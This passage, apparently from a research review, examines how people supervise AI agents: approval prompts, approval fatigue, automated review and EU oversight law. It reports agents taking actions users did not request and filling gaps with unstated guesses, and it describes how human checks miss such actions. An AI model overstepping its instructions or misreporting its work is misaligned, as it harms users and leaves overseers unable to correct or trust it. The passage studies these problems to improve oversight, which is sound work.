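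The result also differs from that of the second Berlin experiment, in which students who had seen the aid fail early checked more thoroughly for the rest of the session. Those students had to detect the early failure, a wrong diagnosis, themselves. Here the automatic checks flagged the problem, and participants may have learned to rely on the checks.

### How poor learning could lead to poor checking

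Programmers who rated themselves more skilled in Python fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but chance alone would produce a link this strong only about one time in 25. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Together, the two experiments suggest how the harms could compound. An engineer who has an assistant write unfamiliar code may finish without learning how that kind of code goes wrong. If an agent later makes a mistake writing similar code, the engineer would not know what to test and, like the accountants, would have little choice but to trust the software.

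To estimate the effect roughly, suppose a team's agents produce 100 hidden defects like those in the experiment. The team would miss 61 at the intermediate programmers' rate, but 83 if its members never got beyond the beginners' rate. The agents would have to produce about 27% fewer hidden defects to make up for the difference. That may well happen, since agents are improving quickly, but the team would then depend on them more.

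The link between the experiments is uncertain. Shen and Tamkin measured knowledge of one library after an hour, and beginner and intermediate programmers differ by much more than that. Participants in the checking study already differed in skill, so the better programmers may have caught more defects because they were more careful or more interested. No study described here follows the same people from learning with AI to checking an agent's code.

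In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a simple web game with one of two AI tools. One was an agent that edited the student's files, with a confirmation step for its changes. The other was a chatbot that supplied only short, generic pieces of code, so the students had to write the program themselves. Everyone then answered questions about their own code and added features to the game using only the chatbot.

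Students with the agent produced more accurate games at first but understood them less. Shown two versions of a piece of code, they picked out their own 59% of the time, compared with 96% for the chatbot group. They identified the purpose of a piece of their code 63% of the time, compared with 86% for the chatbot group. The two groups did about equally well at predicting what a change to the code would do and at adding the new features. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the agent gave students better code to build on, which made up for their weaker understanding.

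Among students who used the agent, those who accepted changes by just typing the next request answered 62% of the questions correctly, while those who approved each file separately answered 78% correctly. These groups had only six and seven students, and those who approved each file had also done better on a test beforehand. Even they understood their code less well than the average student in the chatbot group. The researchers planted no defects, so the study does not show whether poorer understanding made students worse at catching the agent's mistakes.

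### Other ways to catch mistakes

AI agents can help the person who assigned a task to another agent check the result. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI agents that review code, using bugs from real projects. The best agent's top five findings included 71.9% of the bugs. By design, half the bugs were ones that human reviewers had caught before the code went into the project and half were ones that people discovered later, so the humans' 50% score does not show that they are worse than the AI. The agent found 64.2% of the bugs that the reviewers had missed, so together they would have caught about 82%. Somebody still has to judge whether the agent's findings are right, which takes skill, though it is easier than thinking of every possible problem.

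Understanding the task may be more useful than knowing how to program. An accountant who has never written Python may still know that a refund must reduce the total. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. An AI model rated how well each user understood the task and whether the session succeeded. Users rated as novices achieved "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

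This is only partly reassuring about checking. Anthropic counted passing tests or saved code as evidence of success, but the code with hidden defects in the Singapore-led study also passed its tests. The ratings may also have influenced each other, because the model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A user whose session went badly for other reasons might have looked like a novice.

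### Longer studies of programmers

Most studies that follow programmers for months or years do not measure their skill. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed two years of activity by 800 developers and found that AI users wrote much more code and deleted much more. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers for six months to study how they experienced working with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviewed the available research designs and found none that linked, on a meaningful scale, people's use of a general AI assistant to their own later unaided performance.

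The closest long-term evidence on skill comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among those who had qualified for elite international competitions, where there was no such link. The elite programmers may have used AI to support their practice while others used it to replace practice. But the study did not assign who used AI, and people who were already struggling to improve may have turned to it more often.

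## How people approve the actions of AI agents

The coding agent in the hidden-defect experiment changed files without asking, so its users could only catch mistakes afterwards. Many agents instead ask for permission before they run a command, send a message or spend money. This confirmation step lets a person prevent a mistake, but only if they look at what they are approving.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

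Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to pay the month's suppliers. She can approve each payment before the agent makes it. She can approve a plan, such as a list of payees and amounts, and then let the agent work. She can watch its progress and interrupt if something looks wrong. Or she can leave it alone and review the result.

When an agent pays a firm's invoices, approving each action could stop any single wrong payment, but it produces the most prompts and shows each payment apart from the rest of the job. Reviewing the agent's plan reveals misunderstandings early, such as an intention to pay an invoice that the firm disputes, but the agent may still carry out a good plan badly. Watching the agent work requires steady attention to a screen on which little goes wrong, and Bainbridge doubted that people could keep this up for much more than half an hour. Reviewing the result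 takes the least effort and suits work that is easy to undo, but it happens after the money has left the account.

Users can also write standing rules, for example that the agent may always read files but never delete them, or they can leave the approvals to another AI.

### What users of Claude Code choose

The most detailed usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

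By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking for approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users let AI agents act without case-by-case approval more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

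Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the pattern may also arise because people who dislike giving an agent freedom stop using it before they reach 750 sessions. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. They did so to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had got enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

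Human oversight is also less common in complex tasks. When developers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of the agents' actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% in complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

### Why a 97% approval rate does not prove automation bias

An approval rate alone doesn't show how well people check an agent's actions. Suppose Claude Code asks permission 1,000 times and users refuse 30 times, an approval rate of 97%. If exactly those 30 actions were wrong, the users checked perfectly. If 60 were wrong, they approved at least 30 mistakes. If only five were wrong, they refused at least 25 acceptable actions. The same problem applies to the doctors who accepted 98.9% of an AI's insulin doses. Nobody had planted a wrong dose, so the rate doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught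 one.

Users refused 3% of actions but rejected 39% of plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. They may, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A programmer might reject a sensible plan because she wants the work done in a different order, but would seldom have reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. If a product learns from past approvals which actions to stop asking about, it may stop asking about actions that users approved because they were too tired to review them carefully.

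A careful user may also be unable to tell what a prompt would allow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything the script does. These are reports of problems, so they do not show how often approval works.

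### Automated review as the default

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would use automated review unless the user had chosen otherwise. In automated review, a separate check examines each action the agent proposes, allows those it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. The user no longer confirms most actions but can still watch the agent, interrupt it and review the result. In October the company extended the default to most of its Claude apps.

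Anthropic supported the decision with an experiment that planted errors. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. The automated check judged the same commands.

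| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the automated check caught 937 (89%). The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so having a person review those commands would have raised the share caught from 89% to 89.6%.

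Testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading as prompts pile up. Some of the decline could instead reflect who reached the later prompts, since people who approve quickly may also get through more of them.

This experiment is much better evidence of over-reliance than the 97% figure, but it probably understates how carefully people guard their own work, because the testers worked in a practice environment where they lost nothing if a file was deleted. The comparison covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would catch all of them and be useless, so a fair comparison would also need the share of harmless commands that each reviewer refused. Anthropic also chose commands that were clearly dangerous, and a person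 may have more of an advantage when a command looks harmless but isn't what they wanted.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

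Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the agent, and fewer interruptions make it practical to leave the agent running for hours on large tasks. In the announcement, it also promotes the feature by reporting that users at business customers who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes. This doesn't make the experiment wrong, and the gap between 14% and 89% is too large for modest flaws to explain. But an independent test that included harmless commands would be a better basis for a default that affects so many people. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service.

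### What people notice and what they miss

People did much better at approving actions in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had an AI model review the actions, and the last wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action.

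The group with rules blocked the smallest share of the agent's unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Its 35 members let through 148 of 245 such actions, or 60%, which implies roughly 40% for people who approved each action and 46% for automated review. The rules decided few actions in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they usually said yes, and 133 of the 148 actions went ahead with a participant's approval. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show why people with rules approved more.

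In Yan's study, people who approved each action did at least as well as the automated review, the reverse of Anthropic's result. The difference may come from how many prompts people saw and how many of those were bad. Yan's participants saw 18 actions, and more than a third were overreach, which would keep most people alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of routine ones, which is closer to ordinary use.

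*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how people watch and interrupt an agent. Twenty-two participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on eight others. The tasks took place on mock websites, each with a manipulative design such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Participants supervised the agent by watching a recording, which they could pause or skip if they disagreed with it.

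Participants avoided ten of the 16 designs more often when supervising the agent, four equally often and two less often. With the ticked box, for example, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. The agent may account for much of the improvement. On its own, Operator had avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user at the other five. Supervised avoidance was above 90% for those 11, but ranged from 25% to 82% for the five where Operator had asked. Only about a dozen people supervised each task, so the individual percentages are rough, but they suggest that stopping to ask does little good if the user then agrees.

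Supervisors also saw less of the page. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. One participant said of the products the agent had not selected, "I did not even see other ones". People checking whether the agent clicked correctly may not consider what else it could have clicked.

Reviewing a finished result is hard when the agent has filled a gap with a guess. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of a Microsoft agent that browses the web. In the first, 12 people had the agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three of those six users noticed, but none of the three found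 the right figure.

The researchers then tested different ways of summarising the agent's work with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short written account linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between displays. Several participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable, which helps explain the ranking. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price.

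In the third study, 12 new participants each checked some answers with the agent's ordinary log and others with a display that combined the checklist with links to the evidence. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the log, which is no meaningful difference. Those who spotted an error took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the log. But when participants mistook a wrong answer for a right one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the log. The green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed, because they were based on the agent's own account and could be wrong.

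*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) found that more information did help. It studied actions that are harmless alone but wrong in context. For example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

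Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Twenty people used each display.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact file, recipient and other details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
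| The same facts, with a statement of the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, the rate of bad approvals was 7.9 points lower than with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. On problems that built up over several steps, people approved seven of 30 bad requests with either display. Hossain and colleagues warn that a wrong statement of the consequence could itself cause automation bias, but they did not test one.

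### When a prompt is worth the interruption

Better prompts take longer to read, and every prompt uses some of the attention available for the next. A simple rule weighs these costs. A prompt is worthwhile if

chance of error × harm × chance that the user catches it > cost of interrupting

Suppose the user's time costs €1 a minute and each prompt takes 15 seconds, so an interruption costs €0.25. The agent gets 4% of file edits and 1% of payments wrong. A wrong edit takes three minutes to undo, which costs €3, and a wrong payment can't be recovered. These figures are invented, but the catch rates in the table are those of Anthropic's testers early in a session and after 50 or more prompts.

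| Action | Expected loss without a check | Value of a prompt if users catch 17% | Value if they catch 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible file edit | €0.12 | €0.02 | under €0.01 |
| Irreversible payment of €200 | €2.00 | €0.34 | €0.10 |
| Irreversible payment of €2,000 | €20.00 | €3.40 | €1.00 |

Each prompt costs €0.25, so asking about the file edit isn't worthwhile, because it would save at most €0.12 even if the user caught every mistake. Asking about the €200 payment is worthwhile if the user is fresh but not if they are tired. Asking about the €2,000 payment is worthwhile in either case, though fatigue removes about 70% of the benefit.

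The rule assesses each prompt separately, so it leaves out the prompt's effect on later ones. Fifty prompts about file edits would cost €12.50 in interruptions and prevent about €1 of harm. If they also lowered the user's catch rate from 17% to 5%, the next prompt to approve a €2,000 payment would be worth €2.40 less. An agent that asks about every action can therefore give less protection against the most serious mistakes.

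The rule can also help choose a display. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people took 17 seconds longer with the statement of consequences than with the short description, but the share of bad requests they caught rose from 45% to about 76%. At €1 a minute, the extra time is worth its cost when the expected loss is above roughly €0.90, as it is for both payments but not for the file edit. People would probably catch a smaller share of bad requests with either display in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of requests are bad.

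To apply the rule, an agent has to estimate the chance of error and the harm. Reversibility is often easier to judge than the chance of error, because an agent that has misunderstood a task may still rate its chance of error as low. This is a reason for agents to ask mainly before actions that are hard or impossible to undo. Similarly, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft told a US government consultation that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

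### Published models of when to ask

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models when users should check an agent's work during a long task. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes ten steps without an error only 35% of the time. A user who checks only at the end may have to search all ten steps for the first mistake, and the agent must redo everything from there. A check after step five limits the search and the rework, but takes time even when nothing is wrong. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

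In a test with 48 people and a simulated agent, tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks during the task and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The extra checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, saved almost nothing when it came midway, and added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the extra checks.

This model is narrower than the rule above. It counts only time, and assumes that users find every error they check for and that the agent can redo any step. In the researchers' pilot study, participants missed an existing error in five of 40 trials. Because the model counts only time, it would also give little reason to stop before a payment that takes two seconds to send. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

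*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires as prompts accumulate. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of prompts, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further prompt, down to a floor of 20%. When fatigue began after 25 prompts, the system let through 57% of dangerous actions if it asked about all 125 actions in the test, and 42% if it asked about only the riskiest 64% of them. Both figures are high because Turan chose mostly hard cases. The best share to ask about depends on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured in people. Anthropic's testers also caught less as prompts accumulated, but their catch rate started at 17%, compared with 100% for the simulated reviewer.

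People who run several agents at once also have to decide which one to answer first. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled agents that need missing information, such as which time zone a sales report should use. They found that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits, and that no ranking based on each agent's own situation is always best, because answering one question delays the others. In 864 simulated cases, their method of coordinating the questions cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. They assume that the person always answers correctly, which is more reasonable for a question about the person's own wishes than for a request to approve a command.

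### What developers tell their models

Developers also influence when agents ask for approval through documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to avoid needless waiting on long tasks, for instance by making its choices easy to reverse. But it calls for special caution before destructive actions, on the grounds that a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile then, which is close to the rule above without the numbers. OpenAI's Model Spec has the model work within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, which can cover acceptable side effects and when to pause for approval.

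Claude's constitution treats relying on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in their interest. The Model Spec's guidance on dependence, added in October 2025, concerns emotional reliance and isolation from other people more than professional skill.

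The constitution's test works best when users state their goals. Many will not mention that they need to remain able to check the agent's work, and may not have thought about it. An engineer in a hurry might sincerely endorse having an agent write unfamiliar code today, then regret it months later when the code fails and nobody on the team understands it. These documents also state what developers want, and are not evidence of what their models do. Usage data reported by The Decoder shows that when Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to get approval before acting 11% of the time and to offer the user a choice between approaches 35% of the time.

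### Article 14 and the limits of required oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. This applies particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

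An AI agent does not fall under Article 14 just because it acts. The article would probably cover an agent that rejects job applications, but it usually would not cover a coding agent. For the hiring agent, the power to intervene and stop it may matter more than the warning about recommendations, since it may not make any.

The Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

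Knowing about automation bias is weak protection against it. The Berlin students knew that their aid could be wrong, and the Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training in evaluating a language model's output, but both groups still followed wrong advice. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. US device rules similarly cover whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation, but not whether they will.

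In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. Green argued that requiring oversight also does harm, because it makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt and shifts blame from the agency that bought the system to the employee who approved its output. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both before the agency goes ahead.

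The bail studies partly support Green. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges who overrode the algorithm did worse than it would have. But the Dane County judge did better than the score alone would have. Human oversight can therefore be worth having, but only evidence from the particular setting can show whether it is.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising an agent can wear down the abilities needed to supervise it. They extend Bainbridge's argument to people who approve an agent's work all day and seldom do that work themselves. They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points, and employers to rotate supervisors and protect time for practising the underlying skill. These are proposals in a position paper, and the Polish endoscopists' results are a reason to test whether practice time helps before relying on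 it.

Employers that use agents could fairly easily gather the evidence Green demands. They could occasionally replace a routine prompt with a harmless imitation of a dangerous one, as Anthropic's vendor did, and count how many their staff refuse. If staff catch only one in seven, a record showing that a person approved every action would satisfy an auditor even though the approvals provided little protection.
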